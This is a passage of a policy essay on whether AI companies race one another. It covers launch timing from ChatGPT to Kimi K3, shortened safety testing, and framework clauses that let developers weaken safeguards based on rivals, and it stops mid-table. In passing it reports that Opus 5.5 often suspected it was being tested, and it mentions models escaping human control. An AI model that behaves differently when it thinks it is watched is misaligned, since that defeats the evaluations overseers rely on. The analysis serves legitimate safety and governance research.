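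On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, disputed this in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), arguing that Kissinger and the other main participants had known the consequences full well. *Kissinger the Revisionist*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, recalled that the Senate had also warned him, voting 72 to 6 for a resolution that urged a halt to deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

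Kissinger's statements at the time support Krepon on the main point. In June 1969 he called early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme a "massive problem" for his effort to prevent a ban, so he knew that Soviet MIRVs were likely. But he misjudged how soon they would matter. In June 1972 he assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the SALT I agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. By March 1973 he was privately predicting an "unbelievable strategic problem" if nobody limited them.

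Some Soviet experts also understood that a missile with many warheads makes a tempting target, and they preferred the design with four warheads to the one with six. The leadership wanted as many warheads as possible and approved both. According to Arbatov and Dvorkin, nobody at the top could safely suggest that Soviet weapons might provoke an American attack.

Not knowing the combined effect therefore explains less here than it does for Kahn's railway travellers. A few officials in Washington controlled every American step, so this was not the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute that no one person seems responsible. The officials who gave the clearest warnings could not make the decision, and those who could were weighing different alternatives. Smith compared a world in which both countries had MIRVs with one in which neither did, whereas Nixon and Kissinger compared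 having MIRVs with not having them while Soviet missile numbers kept rising. In their comparison, MIRVs helped at once and would do harm only when the Soviet Union caught up. A ban meant an immediate fight with the Pentagon, and its benefit depended on Soviet consent.

Fisher faced a similar choice but had less room to avoid it. His critics were right that Dreadnought would devalue the old fleet, but the American ships would have devalued it anyway once they were at sea. Only an agreement among the naval powers could have preserved the fleet's value. Britain had no such agreement to offer, whereas Nixon had Smith's plan and would not let him propose it.

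## AI launches and how rivals responded

Historians can read what Nixon's advisers wrote about MIRVs, but most of the AI companies' internal papers are still private. Evidence about why these companies launched products when they did comes from executives' public statements, leaked memos and employees who talk to reporters. There is enough of this evidence to compare four launches since 2022.

### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

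In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot called Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reported that he wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei gave the same reason in a podcast interview reported by NDTV in 2026, adding that a race might have left too little time to make the systems safe.

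OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision. OpenAI (2022) said it released the chatbot to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports another motive, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told employees to fast-track a competing one. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

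OpenAI may have wanted feedback and also wanted to get it before Anthropic did. The work took two weeks after Altman's order, but how much time the order saved depends on what OpenAI had already planned. If it had been planning a chatbot for January, the order brought the release forward by a month or two. If it had no such plan, the order sped up the release by more than that.

Amodei withheld Claude so that other companies would not feel pressure to hurry, yet OpenAI apparently hurried when it heard that Claude existed. The decision may still have delayed the public contest somewhat. If Anthropic had launched in late August and OpenAI had responded within two weeks, the contest would have begun almost three months earlier. Amodei told Perrigo that holding back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

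OpenAI does not seem to have expected a race either. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a ChatGPT launch so quiet that many employees missed it, including some who worked on safety. Staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

Google's response is the best evidence that ChatGPT changed a rival's plans. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* recounts that Google declared a "code red". In an internal memo described by Fortune (2023), Google also told one team to put an answer to ChatGPT ahead of its other work. It launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March. Because the memo gives ChatGPT as the reason for the work, the evidence goes beyond the order of events. Google already had similar technology and had been cautious about letting the public use it. ChatGPT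 therefore probably led Google to release a chatbot sooner, but the memo does not show that it made Google able to build one sooner.

Money may have had a larger effect on later models. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI after ChatGPT launched, but it had already made a $1 billion deal with the company years earlier and might have invested more even without ChatGPT's success.

### DeepSeek R1 and a promise to hurry

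The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 reasons through a problem at length before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek published the weights, saying it wanted to support the research community. R1's price drew as much attention as its ability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) lists the price of a million output tokens (fragments of words) as $2.19 for R1 and $60 for o1-preview.

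On 27 January Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Few executives have said so plainly that a rival's launch would change their release dates, but evidence that a release moved is harder to find. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that it would launch in about two weeks. OpenAI may have moved other products. Altman also had a reason to sound energetic on 27 January, because shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA had just fallen 17 per cent.

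R1 more plausibly changed how American companies released models. Four days after promising to hurry, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models and needed a new strategy. In August 2025 it published GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Taboga describes GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron as American companies' response to open competition. This description fits GPT-OSS, which reversed years of policy, much better than Gemma, which Google first released in February 2024, eleven months before R1.

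### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's own "code red"

Google launched Gemini 3, which it called its most intelligent model, on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. About two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising and assistants for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

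The memo is good evidence that Google's progress changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that it changed GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters on launch day that the extra staff had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. Simo had an interest in denying that the company had rushed, but OpenAI could hardly have designed, trained and tested a new model in the 23 days after Gemini 3's release.

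Several companies were already preparing launches for that season. When China's Moonshot released a model in early November, TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* listed Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the launches expected within weeks. Launches this close together would have looked like reactions to one another even if each company had kept to its own timetable.

The "code red" also slowed some other work at OpenAI. Employees moved from the postponed products to ChatGPT, and the company introduced advertising only in 2026. Someone counting only new models would include GPT-5.2 but miss that delay.

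### Kimi K3 and the week after it

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model and the largest open model yet, but behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement doesn't explain the date, but Moonshot had reasons to launch in July. China's main AI conference was about to open in Shanghai, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted, and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares to the public.

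Three large companies released or previewed models in the next eight days. Three others had done so in the eight days before:

| Date in July 2026 | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 |
| 9 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, in three versions |
| 15 | Thinking Machines | Inkling |
| 16 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 |
| 19 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) |
| 21 | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| 24 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |

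The list is incomplete. News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026) also includes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released the same week as GPT-5.6. But the list is enough to show that launches were about as frequent before K3 as after it, and K3's release cannot have caused the earlier ones.

The evidence of a response to K3 is strongest for Alibaba, which announced its model before any test results were available. According to The Decoder, Alibaba was probably trying in part to disrupt K3's momentum. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba later published the model's weights, although it had kept earlier Max models closed since January 2025. However, Alibaba previewed the model at the Shanghai conference and might have done so even without K3.

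The date is the only connection between Gemini 3.6 Flash and K3. In *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, Forlini (2026) did not mention K3 and instead reported that business customers were complaining about large AI bills. Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price.

Taboga treats the Google and Anthropic launches as competitive responses. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back trained models and release them when a rival advances. Taboga finds the dates consistent with this but no public evidence to confirm it. If the commentators are right, K3 led the companies to sell models they had already trained sooner than planned.

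### Shorter intervals, and what counts as a release

Anthropic has always used the Opus name for its high-end models, so they form a fairly consistent series. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the first four dates below, and reports of the later launches give the rest.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
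| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The first three intervals between Opus releases average 86 days and the last four average 57, so Anthropic now waits about a third less time between them than it did in 2025. The dates also allow a rough check on whether K3 sped up the release of Opus 5. The two intervals before Opus 5 average 56 days, and at that pace it would have come out on 23 July, one day before it did. Anthropic could have planned a later release and moved it up after K3, but the dates show no acceleration after K3.

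Other companies' intervals are less regular. OpenAI took 97 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, 29 days from there to GPT-5.2, and 77 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.2 came out after Gemini 3, so the 29-day interval may reflect a response to it. The 77 days include a delay that the US government requested over security concerns, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*. DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, but its pace was faster if V3.1 and V3.2, which it released in between, count as new versions.

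GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the largest collection of release dates, covering 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The data was collected to study how often Europeans got models late. It could also show how the time between releases changed by year and company, though only for those four American companies.

Monthly totals are harder to interpret. NDTV, citing a count by the newspaper Nikkei, reported that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. NDTV put the American total at 10 to 12 or more, but included variants and specialised versions. Amodei and Altman called for slower development that month. Days later, on 22 September, their companies released cheaper models within hours of each other, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*.

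### How long companies test

A company that wants to launch sooner can shorten its safety tests. Most public evidence of this concerns OpenAI. The company spent six months preparing GPT-4 for release. In 2024 the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that OpenAI had squeezed the tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, when they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

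These reports support the same conclusion, but they describe one company and rely on people who were unhappy enough to talk. OpenAI did not spend all of GPT-4's six months on testing, so the figures do not measure quite the same thing. If OpenAI is right about automation, the number of days is also a poor measure of testing. It would be better to measure what share of its planned tests a company finished before launch and whether it had time to fix the problems they revealed.

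More time for testing does not guarantee better information. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 often suspected it was being tested, and acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, a problem that another month of the same tests would not solve.

Government requests, as well as competition, now affect how long developers test their models. In June 2026 Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported. OpenAI launched it widely in July after further tests and meetings with officials. The government's request lengthened testing during one of the busiest release periods so far.

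### What a rival's launch costs

In Gan's model, most of the pressure to race comes from the commercial value of being early. If a rival's launch costs a company little, it has less reason to respond. Taboga compared share prices around the launches of R1 and K3:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
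| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The whole market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. According to Taboga, R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, whereas K3 gave customers another supplier at roughly the usual price. The added competition hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with similar open models and few other businesses. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. On this evidence, K3 put more pressure on Moonshot's Chinese rivals than on its American ones.

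These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the launches caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Investors can also misjudge a launch's effects. The collapse in chip demand that they feared after R1 did not happen, and NVIDIA's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

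University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) describes research by Daniel McCarthy and colleagues at Maryland, McGill University and the University of Southern California that tracked mobile app use worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025. Use grew across the whole market at every major launch, with little sign that one company's gains came from its rivals. ChatGPT had about 79 per cent of the market, Gemini 12 per cent and Claude less than 1 per cent, though Claude earned more than 40 times as much per user as Gemini.

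If companies hurry because they fear losing users, this finding suggests that the fear is exaggerated. But the market was growing so quickly that use would probably have risen after any random date. To show that launches caused the growth, the researchers would need to compare launch weeks with similar weeks that had no launch. Upgrades may also attract fewer people than they used to. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati reported in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that some OpenAI staff had noticed a worrying change in how users responded to improvements, which had brought surges in use in earlier years.

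Mobile app data also leave out the developers and businesses that send requests to models directly. Taboga estimated their behaviour from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the closed models of four leading American laboratories fell from 64 to 23 per cent of its traffic. Traffic to those models still grew almost fortyfold, but the marketplace as a whole grew faster. A company whose share falls while its business grows may race to protect that share before growth slows. McCarthy and colleagues also expect competition to become harsher when growth slows.

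### Early models and their likes

Small developers also race each other. When a company publishes a popular open model, others adapt it for particular uses and post the results on Hugging Face. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 such adaptations of 805 models released in 2024 to see whether later adaptations received fewer likes from other users.

With downloads held constant, each extra day of waiting lowered the logarithm of likes by 0.0011, so an adaptation posted 100 days later received roughly 10 per cent fewer likes. Crowding mattered less, as doubling the number of adaptations of the same model posted in a week was associated with about 4.5 per cent fewer likes for each.

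Part of the penalty for lateness may come from the way the researchers counted. They recorded each adaptation's total likes on 3 February 2026, regardless of when it had appeared. If a company released a model in January 2024, an adaptation posted the same week had about two years to collect likes, but one posted a year later had about one. The researchers also acknowledge that likes measure popularity, not technical quality or safety. They found a reason for developers to hurry, but did not show that developers hurried or that their work got worse because of it.

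### Earlier releases, smaller updates and faster progress

Counting releases can mix up three effects of competition. Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 12 points a year on some test, and it releases a new model every December.

After a rival's launch, a laboratory that releases one model each December might release a finished model in November instead. Customers would get that model a month sooner, but the next one would not necessarily come any earlier. The laboratory might instead start releasing a smaller update every three months. The number of releases would quadruple, but each December's model would be no better than before. Or it might speed up its research and gain 15 points a year instead of 12. It would then reach the 12-point level after 9.6 months, about ten weeks early, but if it still released only in December, the number of releases would not change.

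Only the last of these makes the laboratory itself reach a new level of capability sooner. Even a clear response to a rival can be small. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic moved its announcement of Opus 4.6 forward by 15 minutes, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex less than half an hour later, according to Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex Launch Within Minutes*. Opus 5 mainly made an existing level of capability cheaper. ChatGPT gave the public an easy way to use abilities that OpenAI's earlier models largely had.

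Earlier releases can speed up later progress because they bring in sales revenue sooner. To detect this effect, researchers would need more than release dates. They would need to set a performance level in advance and record when each laboratory first reached it, including with unreleased models.

### More chips, better tools and crowded calendars

Launches might also have become more frequent without any rivalry. Laboratories have far more computing power than in 2022 and can train several models at once. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that training Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million, and predicted that frontier models would soon cost about $1 billion each. News Anyway reported that by July 2026 Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

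AI also does part of the research. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run. A laboratory with such a tool can finish its next model sooner, whatever its competitors do.

Simply subtracting these influences and attributing the rest to competition would be a mistake. A company may buy more chips because a rival has launched a better model. Comparing only companies with equal computing power would then remove part of competition's effect. The same is true of AI research tools if companies build them to keep up with one another.

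When launches are very frequent, a rival's release within a week of a launch is almost no evidence of a response. alckasoc (2026) counted eight flagship releases in 19 days of April 2026. If companies ignored one another and launches came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given week would be about 95 per cent (1 − e^(−7×8/19)).

### A study that could isolate a launch's effect

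Finance researchers already use release dates to study share prices. For example, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines returns over the few days around each of 29 frontier releases. A similar study of rivals' behaviour would need information on what they had planned before each launch.

Laboratories could give an independent body a sealed copy of their schedules every week, listing each model's planned release date and safety tests. Researchers could open the copies a year later, when they were less commercially sensitive. Suppose planned dates slip by three days in an ordinary week, as is common in large projects, but become four days earlier in the week after a rival's launch. The launch would then be associated with a planned release date seven days earlier than otherwise expected. The schedules would also show whether the laboratory had cancelled any safety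 tests to release the model sooner.

That association could have another cause, such as a delivery of new chips to both companies. Launches whose dates changed for reasons unrelated to competition would be a better test. The government's request to delay GPT-5.6 is one candidate. Another is Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew on 12 June 2026 after the government restricted its export, and put back on sale on 30 June. If other laboratories relaxed their schedules while Fable 5 was unavailable and tightened them when it returned, competition would be a likely reason. These cases are imperfect, because the same officials might have been about to delay the other laboratories' models too.

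Researchers could use regional delays to test whether a launch enlarges the market for AI apps. GovAI found that 11 per cent of the releases it studied reached the European Union late or not at all, and the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived there 71 days after its American launch. Researchers could compare the use of all AI apps in Europe and the United States during those 71 days. They could not measure the effect on rival developers this way, because a laboratory in Paris learns of an American launch as soon as one in California does.

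Researchers can use simulations when natural experiments are scarce. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market in which language models make decisions for AI companies, funders and regulators. A researcher could run such a market twice, with and without a particular launch. But the result would depend on how the simulated companies make decisions, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Dave and colleagues offer their simulation as a source of hypotheses to test.

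The study of sealed schedules would also need many launches. If changes in planned dates typically varied by 20 days between launches, an average over 29 independent launches would have a standard error of 3.7 days (20/√29). Researchers could then reliably detect an acceleration of two weeks, but could easily miss one of five days. They would also have to follow each laboratory's next model to learn whether the time saved on one release brought any later capability sooner.

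## Company rules that measure risk against competitors

Several companies have written down in advance how a rival's behaviour may change their own precautions, though executives seldom admit that a rival's launch changed a release date. These rules appear in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of a model's weights. They take time and money, so a company that allows itself weaker safeguards can release its next model sooner.

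Company frameworks often rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Companies find this easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are. But the estimate depends heavily on which baseline they choose.

### Twenty attacks a year, plus two

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. If a new model helps amateurs break into computer networks about as much as a model already on sale does, it adds a lot of risk relative to the pre-AI baseline and almost none relative to the post-AI one.

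Suppose there would be 20 serious cyberattacks a year without modern AI, and each company's rules allow any release that adds no more than 2 a year. Companies A and B take turns releasing models, and all their models stay available.

| Release | Company | Attacks a year afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since before modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 24 | 2 | 4 |
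| 3 | A | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | B | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | B | 40 | 2 | 20 |

Every release passes when measured against the post-AI baseline. After *n* releases there are 20 + 2*n* attacks a year, and this total grows without bound. If the companies instead counted everything added since before modern AI, only the first release would pass. A smaller limit only slows the growth. With a limit of 0.1, the companies would reach the same total after twenty times as many releases. The total stays bounded only if the allowance shrinks fast enough. For example, if each release could add half as much as the one before, the additions (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on) would never reach 4.

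Real risks do not add up this neatly, because a company may withdraw an old model when it launches a new one, and defenders may improve. The series shows that a company could reach 40 without breaking the rule.

Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about stating which baseline they used. Some use a fixed baseline to decide when a model is a concern, but a moving one can affect how they respond. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, yet OpenAI may consider rivals' models when it decides what safeguards such a model needs. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly compares some biological abilities with what people could do using the best models of 2023, but Anthropic may cite rivals' models when it decides whether to go ahead.

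### Six companies that look sideways

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, reviewed these frameworks in October 2025. Its paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), counted thirteen organisations that had published one and found that at least six compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

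| Company and date of text | What the company compares | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Whether a rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a rival has a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could lower its own, on certain conditions |
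| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether public models of similar ability have weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe could happen without this particular model | The model counts as critical only if it could not |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | What the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | The model may count as less dangerous |
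| Amazon, February 2025 | What the model adds to public research and existing tools | The model may count as less dangerous |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparisons earlier in the process, when deciding whether a model is dangerous at all. Under Meta's test, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be essential to it, so neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Amazon's rule counts as a comparison with competitors only on a broad reading, since its one example of an existing tool is internet search.

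In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt its protocols only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still held that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry uses them.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

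Anthropic's clause of May 2025 was looser. The company could lower its required safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and it did not have to stay more careful than that rival. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using its clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The group considers, among other things, the risk already present from other developers' models. The clause's conditions do not apply to this ordinary judgement, so a rival's release could change a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

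### When copying a careless rival does no harm

The best argument for these clauses is that a costly safeguard achieves little if an equally capable model without it is available. Suppose a company's filters block 100 criminals who want help with a cyberattack, and 95 of them switch to an unprotected model that anyone can download. The filters have then stopped 5 attackers. They also turn away honest security staff, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when commercial models refused to analyse an attack on its systems. A company could reasonably conclude that the money it spends on filters would do more good elsewhere.

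If only 60 of the 100 would switch, the filters stop 40 attackers and the argument is much weaker. Williams and colleagues name three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when one company copies another's weaker safeguards:

- Criminals know that the unprotected model exists and what it can do.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

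They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely. For example, an open model may need expensive hardware, and two models with different strengths can do more damage together than either alone.

The harm a model causes by accident grows with its number of users. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 and has 10 million users, it endangers 100 people. A company with 50 million users that adopted the same standard would endanger 500 more. This is a good objection to copying rivals in general, but it mostly doesn't apply to the clauses, which concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Loss of control is a more relevant example, because a second company can nearly double the danger. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 per cent.

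The defence also lapses if the rival adds the missing safeguard, which it can do within a week if it runs the model on its own servers, although nobody can recall weights once they are published. The defence covers only abilities that criminals can already get, so the existence of a less capable unprotected model does not justify training a stronger one or releasing it with weak safeguards.

To justify a change by comparing itself with a rival, a company has to establish how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how the change would affect total risk. It often lacks this information. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, and two companies can achieve equal protection with quite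 different methods.

Wrongly judging a single rival careless matters more than wrongly judging rivals careful, because only the first mistake can lead a company to lower its safeguards. The chance of making that mistake grows with the number of rivals. If a company checks four careful rivals and has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging each, it will judge at least one of them careless 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

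### A sudden fall and a slow rise

Williams and colleagues warn that standards could erode even if companies make no such mistakes, and describe two ways this could happen. In one, a "race to the bottom", a company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage. For example, three companies might have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 7 out of 10. If the third drops to 3 and the other two are allowed to match the weakest rival, they could all be at 3 within weeks.

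If A and B followed OpenAI's condition that it must stay above the rival, this fall would be smaller. They could go down to 4 but not to 3. If C later fell to 1, they could go to 2. If all three companies had this condition, none could undercut the lowest, so the fall has to begin with a company that never accepted it. After that, the least careful developer determines how low the others can go, which is slightly above its own level.

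The "boiling frog" pattern can occur even if no company defects. Each company makes a small change that it can defend, and nobody adds up the changes, as in the series from 20 attacks to 40. Williams and colleagues point out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same pattern, which it calls "risk creep".

Both patterns are possibilities inferred from the wording of the rules, and Williams and colleagues do not report a company that used its clause. They also mention pressures in the other direction. Customers may trust a careful company more, and a company that weakens a safeguard after recognising the danger would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

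Rules that compare a system with others can raise safety standards. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so a railway that improves its brakes raises the standard for the next one. The AI clauses lower standards because they let a company compare itself with the worst protected model instead of the best.

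### Smaller steps at the same speed

The AI researcher David Krueger has made the simpler objection that a developer can meet a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps, without slowing down. For example, a company whose limit is 2 extra attacks a year per release might plan a December release that would add 6. It can instead release a third of the improvement in April, another third in August and the rest in December. Each release then adds 2 attacks a year and passes. The company reaches the same capability on the same date, and the public is exposed to part of the extra risk from April.

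Defenders of staged release recommend small steps like these, and the company may learn something in April that makes the December release safer. But the limit itself contributes nothing to that improvement. Krueger's argument does not show that companies divide their releases to stay within such a limit, and the shorter intervals between Anthropic's Opus models have other plausible causes.

Limiting the risk a company may add per year, instead of per release, would close this gap for a single developer. Krueger had not seen anyone propose such a limit, and noted that the total risk allowed would still grow with the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

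Some rules already count small steps cumulatively. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full reassessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.4 of the policy requires a report on the risks of all the company's public models every three to six months. A company cannot avoid a scheduled review by making its releases smaller. But a review only measures the total risk, and someone still has to decide whether it is too high.

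### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The only exception involving rivals was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

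Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. It had applied only if a rival was a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe, but it now covered any rival whose failure to match Anthropic's safeguards posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic kept its commitment to pause, but a competitor's conduct could now change the safeguards that commitment depended on.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this structure on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. The company also sets itself public safety goals that it calls ambitious but says are not hard commitments. It regularly publishes Risk Reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

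Anthropic's main argument for the change was that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a responsible developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe even if its rivals don't hold back, but the model assumes that all labs are identical. Anthropic's argument works only if its presence at the frontier reduces the risk from its rivals by more than its own models add. It could reduce that risk through its research, its example or its lobbying. The net effect may be positive, but the policy includes no estimate of it.

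In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons for it. It had found its capability thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considered its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

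Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. That counts in its favour. The timing, however, supports its critics, because the company loosened its commitments as they were becoming more likely to constrain it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult.

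The size of this change depends on how firm the old promise had been. Anthropic described its previous policy as reducing risk regardless of what other developers did, but this leaves out the clause on rivals that it had added in 2024. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others made none. The employee granted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

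### The case the appendix leaves out

Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay, which it set out in an appendix on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
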